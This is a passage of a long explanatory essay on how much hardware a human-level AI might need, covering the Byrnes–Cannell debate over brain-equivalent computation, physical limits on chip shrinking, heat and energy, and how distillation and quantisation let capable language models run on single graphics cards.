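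Byrnes answers with a thought experiment. Suppose the visual cortex worked exactly like a convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies the same detector to every part of an image, but researchers had only invented a simpler type. They would find that both learn similar features in similar layers, and might announce that the visual cortex was a network of the simpler type. They could easily miss how much less data the visual cortex needed. The thought experiment shows that such resemblances are weak evidence about how a system learns, though it doesn't refute Cannell. People need far less text than language models to learn a language. Cannell puts the difference at perhaps a factor of 100 or more, and attributes it to the brain being a much larger network that trains for a shorter time.

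### Is the brain already close to the limit?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that the brain is already about as efficient as a practical machine of its kind can be. Yudkowsky had claimed it uses half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell estimates that the brain does 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave about one electronvolt for each operation, which he thinks is too little for reliable computation on any ordinary machine. He also thinks a vastly better algorithm is unlikely, since evolution kept finding similar solutions in separate species and AI researchers then found them again.

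This argument can't rule out a small machine, because an AI that only matched the brain's efficiency would fit in a shoebox, but it does count against improving on that efficiency by a factor of a million. Energy also matters less for AI than for animals. Byrnes points out that a system using 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts, would cost $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. One eight-chip NVIDIA server draws about that much. A reader of Cannell's first version, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, objected that a superintelligence could just build "a brain the size of a factory". The objection is fair, but it also removes one reason to expect the system to be small.

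Cannell objects to the gaming PC because its graphics card reaches full speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so a table of their connections is mostly zeros, and the card wastes most of its work multiplying zeros. He estimates that a card would need 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to keep up with the brain. It would also have to read about 100 terabytes per second from memory, 100 times what a 4090 can read.

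Byrnes would answer that a person's knowledge compresses to a much smaller size, so the card has less to read. Cannell thinks this compression saves memory but requires more computation, because a compact network has to use all its parameters to answer any question, whereas a large, sparse one can use only the few it needs. By this reasoning, an AI system could have either the brain's low operation count or a 10-gigabyte memory, but not both.

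Byrnes tested Cannell's claim against GPT-3, which stores knowledge compactly. If Cannell were right, GPT-3 should need far more arithmetic than the brain for the same amount of thinking. By Byrnes's estimate, one pass forwards and backwards through the model takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A tenth of the cortex, working for the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, would do ten times as much. Cannell redid the calculation with different assumptions and found the two roughly equal. Neither result shows the large penalty for compactness that Cannell predicts, but equating one pass with one thought is little more than a guess. Byrnes lowered his odds slightly after reading Cannell's criticisms.

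The table shows how many RTX 4090s each estimate would require for arithmetic alone, if the cards ran at full speed.

| Estimate | Operations per second | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ instructions | about 1 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Carlsmith, full range of the mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 1 to 1,200 |
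| Cannell, on dense hardware | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 120 to 1,200 |
| Forecasters on Metaculus, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 |

The figure is the median of 108 forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for a human-level system five years after the first one. Even this figure is well below that of a site with 40,000 much faster chips.

Newer hardware has narrowed the gap too. Cannell put the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, or half a rack. Six of those chips can together read 100 terabytes per second. So hardware that meets Cannell's own figures for memory would fit in one cabinet. He and Byrnes disagree about whether a human-level system needs a PC or a rack. The difference matters a great deal for regulating such systems, but both are far smaller than a datacentre.

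Cannell expects training a human-level system to require 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a single 4090 at least 380 years. On his view, a developer would still need a large cluster to train the system, even if a single rack could run it afterwards.

### Bigger machines and first versions

If a gaming PC could match von Neumann, a datacentre could presumably do far better with the same algorithm. Byrnes replies that safety depends on whether a small system can do something catastrophic, such as design a pandemic, however clever the large ones are. He doubts that the owners of large systems would reliably use them to protect everyone else. He may be right about the danger, but he concedes that larger systems could be more capable. Small superintelligences might exist, but the most capable system would probably be a large one, or a great many small ones running together.

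The first human-level system might also be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster. Byrnes thinks this is far from certain, because researchers test many more ideas on small clusters than on giant ones. A university group or startup that found a much better algorithm might first try to make it work on whatever hardware it had. Still, his odds for the gaming PC allow three years of improvement, so he could be right about the PC even if the first version filled a datacentre.

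The first doubt on his own list is similar. Researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses, make up for it with enormous amounts of hardware, and still not have found the principle several years later. Others would say that the builders of language models are doing exactly this.

### Language models in 2026

By 2026 language models could do much more than when Byrnes made his first estimate. Anthropic's model was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research, under human supervision. This is some evidence against Byrnes's premise, since he thinks language models are badly suited to that kind of work. But in *Foom & Doom 1* he had set a higher bar, a system that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

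Byrnes has kept his premise but changed how he describes it. In June 2026 he added a note to his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, saying he regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs still improve with every version but won't take over the world, and that language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This position is reasonable but harder to test than a plateau, because it is compatible with progress on almost any particular task.

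Byrnes gives a more testable version in a discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Continual learning is the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence, as people do. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that most current systems lack it. A language model can use what is in its working memory, but its weights usually stay fixed after training. Byrnes imagines a model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. He predicts that if someone put several textbooks on the subject into its working memory and asked it to go beyond them, it would fail.

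His reason is that the concepts build on each other. For example, a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. A model has only a limited number of layers to work through such a chain each time it produces a token. For the next token it has to start again with the same weights, so it understands the textbooks no better than before. A human student's brain would change as she read, and after a few weeks she would understand the same pages.

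One critic replied that a model can continue a chain of reasoning past its last layer by writing down what it has worked out and reading it back. Reinforcement learning might also teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook. Another reader pointed to a method the company Sakana published in February 2026 that turns a document directly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes didn't think this counted as real continual learning either.

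Nobody has tested his prediction by running the linear algebra experiment. If a model passed, that would greatly weaken his main reason for calling language models the wrong method, and with it his case for training a superintelligence on one graphics card. His estimate of what it takes to run a human-level system would be less affected, since it is based on the brain. But that estimate would then describe a machine that might be possible one day, while the systems people built would be language models, whose size depends on how far developers can shrink them.

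Language models could also help find the better algorithm. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) also holds that the current design will fall short, but expects it to speed up the search for one that needs much less data and computation. Byrnes thinks language models will help only as other research software does. He isn't sure it matters to him who makes the discovery, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards.

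## How far hardware can shrink

People who expect a superintelligence to fit in a small box usually assume that computers will keep shrinking. Shrinking can mean smaller transistors, less energy per operation, denser memory, or chips placed closer together. These trends have progressed at very different speeds, and one has nearly stopped.

### Smaller transistors

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern processor has billions of them. For decades the number on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, noted around 2000 that two more decades of doubling would lead to computers working at the scale of single atoms. He also warned that Moore's law describes human ingenuity and could stop at any time.

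Transistors are still much larger than single atoms. NVIDIA's H100, announced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). On average, each takes up a square about 100 nanometres on a side, and a single layer of silicon that size has around 70,000 atoms. Process names such as "3 nm" make transistors sound smaller than they are. In a "3 nm" process, neighbouring gates (the parts that turn the switches on and off) are about 48 nanometres apart, and in its 2022 roadmap the industry expected this to fall only to 38 by 2037. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that gates could be as narrow as 0.5 to 3 nanometres, so physics probably allows much smaller transistors than manufacturers plan to make.

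The table shows the plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The figures come from TSMC and the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*.

| Process | Compared with | Power at the same speed | Density | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 3 nm process | 30% lower | over 1.15 times | already under way |
| A16 | N2P, a variant of N2 | 15–20% lower | 1.07–1.10 times | 2027 |
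| A14 | N2 | 25–30% lower | 1.2 times | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | no figure | 1.06 times | 2029 |

TSMC introduced its 3 nm process in 2022. On these figures, a typical chip in 2028 will hold about 1.4 times as many components in the same area, whereas doubling every two years would have given eight times as many. This schedule has already slipped once, as TSMC's A16 process was originally due in late 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026).

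### Less energy per operation

Smaller transistors used to save energy automatically. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A switching transistor uses power proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If engineers halve every dimension, C halves. They could also halve V and double f, which makes the power per transistor ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter of what it was. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

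Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because the supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor is never completely off, and at room temperature lowering the voltage on its gate by 60 millivolts reduces the current at most tenfold. At a supply voltage of 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum, a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, and today's use about 0.7. With the voltage fixed, halving the dimensions doubles the heat per square centimetre even if the chip runs no faster. This extra heat is largely why clock speeds stalled. Desktop processors reached 3 gigahertz in 2002, while an H100 runs at 1.83.

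Efficiency kept improving after 2000, but more slowly. The number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, or about a hundredfold per decade, and every 2.7 years after that, or about thirteenfold per decade. Better transistors account for some of the improvement. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts while idle if they leaked as much as an older design, but could waste as little as 0.01 watts with a newer shape called the FinFET. TSMC's planned processes will contribute less, since two generations of savings between 2022 and 2028 only halve the power. To keep up with the 2.7-year trend, designers would also need other improvements, such as more specialised circuits.

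Much of the remaining energy goes into moving data. A 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), and sending a single bit across the chip takes 600. Reading one 16-bit number from memory outside the chip takes around 80,000, over 500 times the energy of the operation. The capacitance of the wires per centimetre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022, so engineers save energy mainly by making the wires shorter.

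### Denser memory

Processors keep the data they need fastest in on-chip memory called SRAM, which has almost stopped shrinking. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reported that between TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes, logic density rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, but the SRAM cell shrank by only 5%. In an improved version of the 3 nm process, the cell didn't shrink at all. Intel's cells were still shrinking, but more slowly. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) concluded that "the historical scaling is officially dead" and that chipmakers had no practical alternative to using more SRAM.

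SRAM density has recovered slightly since. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that Intel and TSMC have both made SRAM that stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. Lammers gives 32 for TSMC's 5 nm generation, so the gain over three generations is 19%. The cell is still 0.021 square micrometres, the same size as at 5 nm. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, explains that TSMC increased density by shrinking the circuits around the cells, which it can't do indefinitely.

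At this density, the weights of Mistral's Large 4 (1.05 terabytes) would need 0.22 square metres of SRAM, about 270 chips the size of an H100 with no space left for arithmetic circuits. This is why large models are stored in DRAM, a denser but slower kind of memory. AI hardware manufacturers stack DRAM chips and place the stacks right beside the processor, an arrangement called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM.

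Flash memory, which keeps data without power, has gained most from stacking. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* describes a product from the Korean company SK Hynix with 321 layers of cells. It stores 21 gigabits per square millimetre, about 550 times the density of the best SRAM. A rival design with 332 layers should reach 29 gigabits per square millimetre. Large 4 would fit on 400 square millimetres of SK Hynix's flash, half the area of one H100. The 10 gigabytes in Byrnes's original estimate of what a person knows would fit on about 4 square millimetres.

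Storing a mind in a very small space is already easy, if Byrnes is roughly right, but using it at speed is much harder. Flash is far too slow for a processor to read a whole model from it a hundred times a second, and faster memory takes up more space. Flash would therefore help a system that leaves most of its knowledge dormant, as Byrnes thinks people do, much more than a language model that needs a large share of its weights for every token.

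### Closer packing

Since single chips improve slowly, manufacturers now put more of them in one package. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, an area called a reticle, which limits the size of an ordinary chip. TSMC can join several chips on a common base. By 2028 it plans bases the size of 14 reticles, holding about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to AEI, an electronics trade publication. In 2029 it plans to stack chips made with its A14 process directly on each other.

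The American company Cerebras makes a single processor, about 21 centimetres on a side, from a whole wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many chips. Signals between the processor's parts stay on the silicon, but it has only 44 gigabytes of SRAM, less than a sixth of the memory in one Vera Rubin package. Even a chip of this size therefore can't hold a large model without additional memory.

Each of these methods concentrates heat. An NVIDIA GB300 package has two large processor chips and uses 1,400 watts. Ten such chips would use 7,000 watts on a base about 11 centimetres square, producing several times as much heat per square centimetre as an electric hob. In a stack, heat from the lower processor also has to escape through the upper one or the base.

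NVIDIA has used its progress to get more work out of each rack and has let the power rise. Its previous generation used 132 to 140 kW per rack and the current one uses 180 to 230 kW, both with 72 chip packages. Hardware that matched the older rack's performance could now be smaller, but the racks companies buy are as large as before and give off considerably more heat.

### Why heat sets the size

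The silicon in a datacentre takes up hardly any of the building. A 100 MW site has about 40,000 of NVIDIA's current packages. If each contains two processor chips of the H100's area, all the processor silicon on the site would fill about 50 litres, the volume of a medium-sized suitcase. Running chips packed that tightly would give off tens of megawatts and destroy themselves almost instantly. Power equipment, cooling equipment and access space for repairs take up most of the site's volume.

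Sandberg, in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, worked out how heat limits the simplest possible case: a solid sphere of computing material that floats in space and cools only by radiating heat from its surface. If each cubic metre produces P watts, a sphere of radius R produces (4/3)πR³P watts in total. At a surface temperature T it radiates 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius at which the sphere can get rid of its heat:

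R = 3σT⁴/P

A spherical processor overheats if it is too large, because the volume that produces heat grows faster than the surface that releases it. Sandberg took 3,600 kelvin as the highest usable temperature, since ordinary matter melts above that. At that limit, a processor that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre can have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At the power density of the human brain, about 14 watts per litre, the maximum radius is 2 kilometres.

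These limits are generous, because silicon chips stop working far below 3,600 kelvin. At 100°C, or 373 kelvin, the formula gives a maximum radius of about 23 centimetres at the brain's power density and a thirtieth of a millimetre at 100 watts per cubic centimetre. One of today's racks produces perhaps 130 watts per litre, nine times as much as a brain, and a ball with that power density would have to be less than 3 centimetres in radius to stay at 100°C. Radiation grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a material that could compute at twice the temperature would allow a radius 16 times larger and a volume 4,096 times larger.

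Real machines pump water to carry heat from a rack to cooling equipment outside, which can be as large as needed. But pipes take up room, and the more computing material there is inside a sphere, the more pipe has to pass through its outer layers. In Sandberg's model, the computing material in a large sphere grows only with the square of its radius, as surface area does, so pipes fill most of the sphere. For a sphere with a radius of 1 km, built from a hypothetical technology that produces 62 watts per litre, his formula leaves about 0.5% of the volume for computing (he gives 0.1%, apparently a slip). If the technology produced a thousandth of the heat, the share would rise to 86%.

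Pumping coolant also takes energy. In December 1999 Bradbury, a writer on very large computers, told a mailing list that even a one-cubic-centimetre computer might spend tens of per cent of its 100,000 watts on pumping. He thought a planet-sized one would spend over 99.999%. He drew partly on indirect conversations with Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* analysed such machines. He gave no calculation for the planet-sized computer, so the 99.999% figure is best taken as a guess.

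Anyone who wants to shrink a powerful system therefore has to reduce the energy each operation uses. If engineers only made the transistors smaller, they would have to space them out again or leave many switched off.

### The limit for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips can become. They assumed that future chips will still represent information by electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and turn the energy of every switch into heat. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, about the lowest precision that neural networks can use, because it needs the least energy.

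Ho and colleagues calculated the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a given operation, but control circuits could raise this to 3,000. (An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, though many do other jobs.) The energy to charge the wires depends on their length, their capacitance and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range and drew many random combinations of values.

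The central estimate of the limit on chips' energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so dividing by 16 converts this to 16-bit operations. The resulting limit is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, though it could easily be five times higher or lower. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would reach the limit about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s.

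At that limit, the arithmetic an H100 does on 700 watts would take 3.4 watts. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, so a chip at the limit could do the same on a sixth of the brain's power. A site of H100s that uses 100 MW would need only about 500 kW, the power used by two to three of today's racks. Such a system would be much harder to find, though it still wouldn't fit in a desktop computer.

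In practice the gain is likely to be smaller. Ho and colleagues mostly counted the short wires inside the arithmetic units and left out moving data to and from external memory, which already takes hundreds of times more energy than the arithmetic. A language model reads its weights constantly, so a chip with perfectly efficient arithmetic and today's memory would cut energy use by far less than a factor of 207. Designs that compute inside the memory might avoid this problem, but the estimate doesn't cover them or optical links.

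### Erasing bits, and avoiding it

A more basic limit applies to any machine that throws information away. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2.)

Erasing a bit in an ordinary chip releases heat because the bit can be 0 or 1 beforehand but is always 0 afterwards. The laws of physics never let two different states of an isolated system become the same state, so the difference must remain somewhere. In an ordinary chip it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Flipping a bit loses no information and could in principle release no heat. An AND operation, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information because three different pairs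 of inputs give 0.

For each 16-bit operation, the H100 uses about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, though an operation erases more than one. If a 4-bit operation needed 30 erasures and nothing else, its minimum would be about 1/2,500 of Ho and colleagues' estimate for conventional chips. Chips can't close all of that gap, because a transistor that stored so little energy would flip at random. Reliable switching probably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum. With this margin and no losses in the wires, the 100 MW site would need between 2 and 20 kW, at most the power of one of today's eight-chip servers.

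A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing anything. According to Lloyd, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run on reversible operations alone. One of these, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. The gate preserves its inputs, so a second pass restores the original state. A reversible computer can work out an answer, copy it and then run backwards to clear its memory, so the only thing it eventually erases is the copy.

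Bradbury observed that reversible machines need extra circuits, room for intermediate results and time to reverse the calculation. They also have to run slowly, because rapid changes waste energy through something like friction. In Sandberg's model, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth. To do the same work, an operator would then need about 32 times as much hardware, which would give off about 1/32 of the original heat in total. Reversible computing therefore saves power but not necessarily space. It helps most with very large or tightly packed machines, where heat is the main obstacle.

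Today's commercial processors are almost entirely irreversible. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out because they would require substantial changes to the circuits.

### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd calculated the limits that physics sets on a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre, whatever technology it uses. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change into a clearly different state. For a system with energy E, that time is πħ/2E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If all the computer's mass counts as energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its memory, which depends on how many states the matter can be in, is about 10³¹ bits.

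An H100 is more than 10³⁵ times slower than the physical limit Lloyd calculated. He says real computers are so slow because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it does no computing, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. A laptop without these shortcomings would be a plasma at a billion degrees. In the interview *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, he compared it to a thermonuclear explosion and said it would be hard to package.

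No one knows how to build the ultimate laptop, so it can't be used to predict what size a superintelligence would be this century. It does show that a claim such as "physics allows a superhuman mind in a shoebox" greatly understates what physics allows. The practical obstacles are all in materials, manufacturing and cooling.

### Star-sized or ever smaller

Bradbury and the futurist John Smart drew opposite conclusions from these limits. Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) proposed computers the size of a solar system, named after Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell of processors around a star would run on its light and give off waste heat. Each shell further out would run on the waste heat of the one inside it, at a lower temperature, and the outermost shells would be very cold. Spreading the processors thinly would give them a huge surface from which to radiate heat, avoiding the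 need to pump coolant through a solid planet.

Bradbury's design makes sense if the aim is to do as much computing as possible with a star's energy, and if efficiency stays within a few orders of magnitude of known technology. It also requires tolerating long delays, because signals would take hours to cross the outer shells. Bradbury accepted that making the system larger brings diminishing returns.

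Smart (2012), in *The transcension hypothesis*, argued that advanced civilisations move into ever denser, smaller and more efficient forms until they live in something like a black hole. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. He suggests that the idea can be tested, because every civilisation's radio leakage should stop soon after it develops machine intelligence. He argues by analogy with biology, treating miniaturisation as a stage of development that nearly all civilisations go through, like the growth of an embryo. He calls any that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare.

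Physics partly supports the case for miniaturisation. A Matrioshka brain that used the Sun's entire output at the H100's efficiency would perform about 5 × 10³⁸ operations per second, about a trillionth of what Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop would perform. If engineers could get close to Lloyd's limit, improving the laptop would be a better use of effort than building around a star.

But Lloyd's formula also provides an objection to Smart, because the number of operations per second depends on a system's energy and not its volume. Squeezing a kilogram into a smaller space doesn't let it compute more, but it does let the parts exchange results sooner. In the one-litre laptop, each bit flips about ten billion times while light crosses the machine, so distant parts have to work almost independently. If the same matter were compressed into a black hole, light could cross it in about the time a bit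 takes to flip, so all the parts could work together. It would have less memory, though, and it is far from clear that anyone could read the answer.

A civilisation that wanted more computing in total would still need more matter and energy, however dense its machines were. Smart's "invariably" holds only if every civilisation values density or speed over quantity, and a single exception that kept expanding could be visible across a galaxy. Bradbury's picture assumes less about motives, because it needs only some builders who want more computing than a small machine can provide. Smart's also assumes more about engineering, since no known material can compute at anything like the densities he has in mind.

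## How fast a given ability fits on smaller hardware

Chips are improving slowly, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less hardware. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the strongest models of June 2023, had 1.8 trillion parameters according to Epoch AI, though OpenAI has never confirmed a figure. A year later Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on difficult science questions and in a public ranking based on users' votes. By those two measures, the same ability needed about 67 times fewer parameters, few enough to fit on a home graphics card.

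### How developers shrink a model

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) helps to train a smaller one (the student). For each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to reproduce these probabilities, which contain more information than the text itself. A sentence about Australia's capital names only Canberra, but the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney would be a more sensible mistake than "blue".

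Developers often use a simpler version, in which the teacher generates many solutions and the student trains on them. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as the teacher and an existing model with about 32 billion as the student. In Epoch AI's data, the original small model scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the distilled model, which needed no more memory, scored 62%.

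Quantisation can shrink the weights as well as the messages between sites. Typically, software saves one shared scale for each small block of weights and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits. With the scales included, Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 bytes at 16 bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, estimates that this typically lowers a model's score by one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

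Rounding some weights more than others saves further space. A programmer known as antirez stored most of DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 2 bits per weight and the more sensitive parts at 8. This reduced the model's 284 billion parameters to 81 gigabytes, an average of 2.3 bits each, so it fits on a 128-gigabyte laptop. Quantisation can't keep saving space at this rate because there is little left to remove below 2 bits.

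A mixture-of-experts design mostly makes a model run faster. An ordinary, or dense, model with 70 billion parameters has to read about 40 gigabytes from memory for every token, even at 4 bits per parameter, so a top MacBook Pro of 2024 produced only 8 to 12 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and the same laptop ran it at 40 to 60 tokens per second. The design therefore suits machines with plenty of fairly slow memory. A graphics card has little memory but reads it quickly, so a dense model usually makes better use of it.

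Developers have also improved small models by training them on more text. The rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter makes training cheap, but a company that will run a model billions of times can save money overall by training a smaller one for much longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that text per parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models get about 20 times as much as the rule recommends. At that ratio, training a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or seven weeks on a thousand H100s.

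Small reasoning models can partly make up for their size by working for longer. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42 on the index with reasoning and 37 without. The model generated nearly four times as much text with reasoning.

### What fits on one graphics card

NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the best gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500. Epoch AI sets aside about 7 gigabytes for the working memory of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 for other software, leaving nearly 23 for the model's weights.

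| Bits per parameter | Parameters if weights filled the card | Parameters with room to run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 billion | about 11 billion |
| 8 | 32 billion | about 23 billion |
| 4, with scales | 59 billion | about 42 billion |

Epoch AI rounds the last figure to 40 billion parameters. Long reasoning leaves less memory for the model itself. At 20,000 tokens, the working memory would take up about 16 gigabytes, so the largest model that fits would have around 25 billion parameters.

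In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on such a card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to each group and found that the small models were 6 to 12 months behind, depending on the test.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a mixture of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
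| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. In its data, Microsoft's Phi 4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, ahead of the 54% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had achieved six months earlier. But in LM Arena, where people judge models' answers, Phi 4 had a lower rating than the GPT-4 of June 2023, a lag of more than eighteen months.

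### Small models in 2026

Epoch AI had not repeated the measurement by November 2026, but small models have kept improving. Artificial Analysis reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on the Artificial Analysis index, eight months after GPT-5's release. That gap is consistent with the earlier lag, but the lag behind GPT-5's best performance was probably longer.

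The small models were also much worse at recalling facts. On a test that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30, and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap to size and says that more reasoning can't close it. A model can't work out somebody's date of birth the way it can work out a proof it has never seen. It could look the date up, since a cheap disk can hold a very large library, but this works less well for knowledge that a system needs to realise what to look up.

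In August Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing" because it scored only one point less than open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis later changed the tests, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model a score of 20. The median for comparable models is 11, so the model is still very good for its size.

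Claims that intelligence doubles at a regular rate call for caution. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model for a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro went from 10 points in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, and calls this a doubling every 10.7 months. The improvement is real, and the laptop's memory didn't grow in that time. But a score of 40 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 20, and the scores are for the full-precision models, not all of which fit on the laptop.

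By November, still smaller models had caught up with those released in the spring. *小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of small open models, uses a newer scale on which the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon scored 263, compared with 254 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April.

### The lag of open models of any size

Epoch AI also measures a shorter lag, between the best closed models and the best open models of any size, which people sometimes confuse with these results. Epoch AI found that this lag was three months on average up to its October 2025 study and, in a second study, four months between January and May 2026. The second study counted an open model as having caught up if the older closed model wasn't significantly better. When the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. In hacking ability, open models were six to seven months behind in October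 2026.

This lag shows how soon outsiders can download a comparable model. It has little to do with making models smaller, because the open models concerned are often enormous. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, within a week of announcing it. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would need about 1.3 terabytes, or the memory of five of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, so few people have the hardware to run it.

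### How much efficiency improves each year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months. This is nearly a threefold reduction each year, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) likewise reports that better training methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

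Other estimates are much higher. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Densing law of LLMs*, found that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark performance halved about every three and a half months, an elevenfold reduction each year.

The two rates describe different savings. A developer can make a model smaller by using more computation to train it, so the number of parameters can fall quickly even if training doesn't become more efficient. The studies also measured ability differently. The slower rate is based on how well models predict ordinary text, while the faster one is based on benchmarks, which developers can tune their models to do well on.

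Price is a third measure. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least threefold a year. Prices also depend on chip costs and profit margins, so they are a poor guide to algorithmic progress.

The saving may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from replacing an older design with the transformer, the design of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with computation, so small training runs have gained much less than large ones. If this is right, an average rate of progress exaggerates how much easier it has become to train a model with a few chips.

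### Why the largest sites keep growing

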